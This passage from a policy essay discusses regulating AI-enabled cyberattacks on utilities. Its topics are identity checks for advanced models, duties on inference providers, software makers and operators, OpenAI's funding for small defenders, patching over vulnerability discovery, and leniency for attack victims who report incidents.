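The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes compulsory identity checks. It argues that regulators probably couldn't separate risky cyber work from routine work, and that some companies would leave the field rather than accept monitoring. It recommends trying tougher penalties, better enforcement and better security practices first. But it says checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas. A law could stay close to that exception by requiring identity checks only for using the most capable models to write working exploits, and leaving code review and the explanation of known flaws open to everyone.

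### Duties on hosts, software makers and operators

Two of the four invented systems would be dangerous even if every frontier developer behaved perfectly. OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, calls on governments to require inference providers, deployers and users, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. Inference providers host and run AI models, and deployers offer models or applications built on them to the public. The blueprint also calls for investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

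OpenAI has an interest in sharing the burden, and it sells security tools to the organisations that would share it. The proposal is still sound in principle, because each of those organisations can act where a model developer can't.

If the water attackers rented their open-weight model from an inference provider, the provider could watch for a customer whose agents scan hundreds of utilities and close the account. A legal duty to watch for this would have to be modest, since legitimate testers also scan networks. It would not affect criminals who run the model on their own computers, but it would cover those who rent it, whom the developer can't cut off because the weights are public.

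Software makers could have stopped the panel finder most cheaply, by shipping every control panel without a shared factory-set password, but the operator could have stopped it too. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine wants governments to pay for the basics before they put AI "on top of insecure infrastructure". These basics start with taking industrial controllers off the public internet and include secure remote access, separate networks, backups, and a named person responsible for security. An authority could check some of these measures from outside, and a tool like the panel finder would suit that job well if the owners gave permission.

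Imposing duties on operators achieves little if small utilities can't afford to comply. In August, more than 120 companies signed an open letter organised by OpenAI. It asked governments and AI companies to help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get AI defences, starting with those that lack the money (TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support.

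Many small operators couldn't run such models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors, as TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* explains. This approach is practical but concentrates the risk, as the attack on ConnectWise showed. A contractor with a powerful model and access to hundreds of waterworks would be an even better target, so the law should hold it to a higher standard than any of its customers.

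Finding more vulnerabilities won't help a utility that already has more fixes than it can install. OpenAI now considers deploying patches a more pressing problem than finding vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*. For the waterworks, the most useful government help might be an engineer who tests the repaired gateway software and installs it at night, or a grant to replace a controller that no longer gets fixes.

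On 13 November, the White House's AI task force said it would encourage regulators to be lenient with victims of AI-powered attacks for at least 12 months, so that fear of punishment does not discourage them from reporting incidents. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, agrees that it would be perverse to punish an organisation for security settings that were adequate a year ago, but wants policies that also push organisations to adapt. Regulators could make the leniency conditional, for example by waiving penalties only for utilities that reported promptly and had removed their factory-set passwords.
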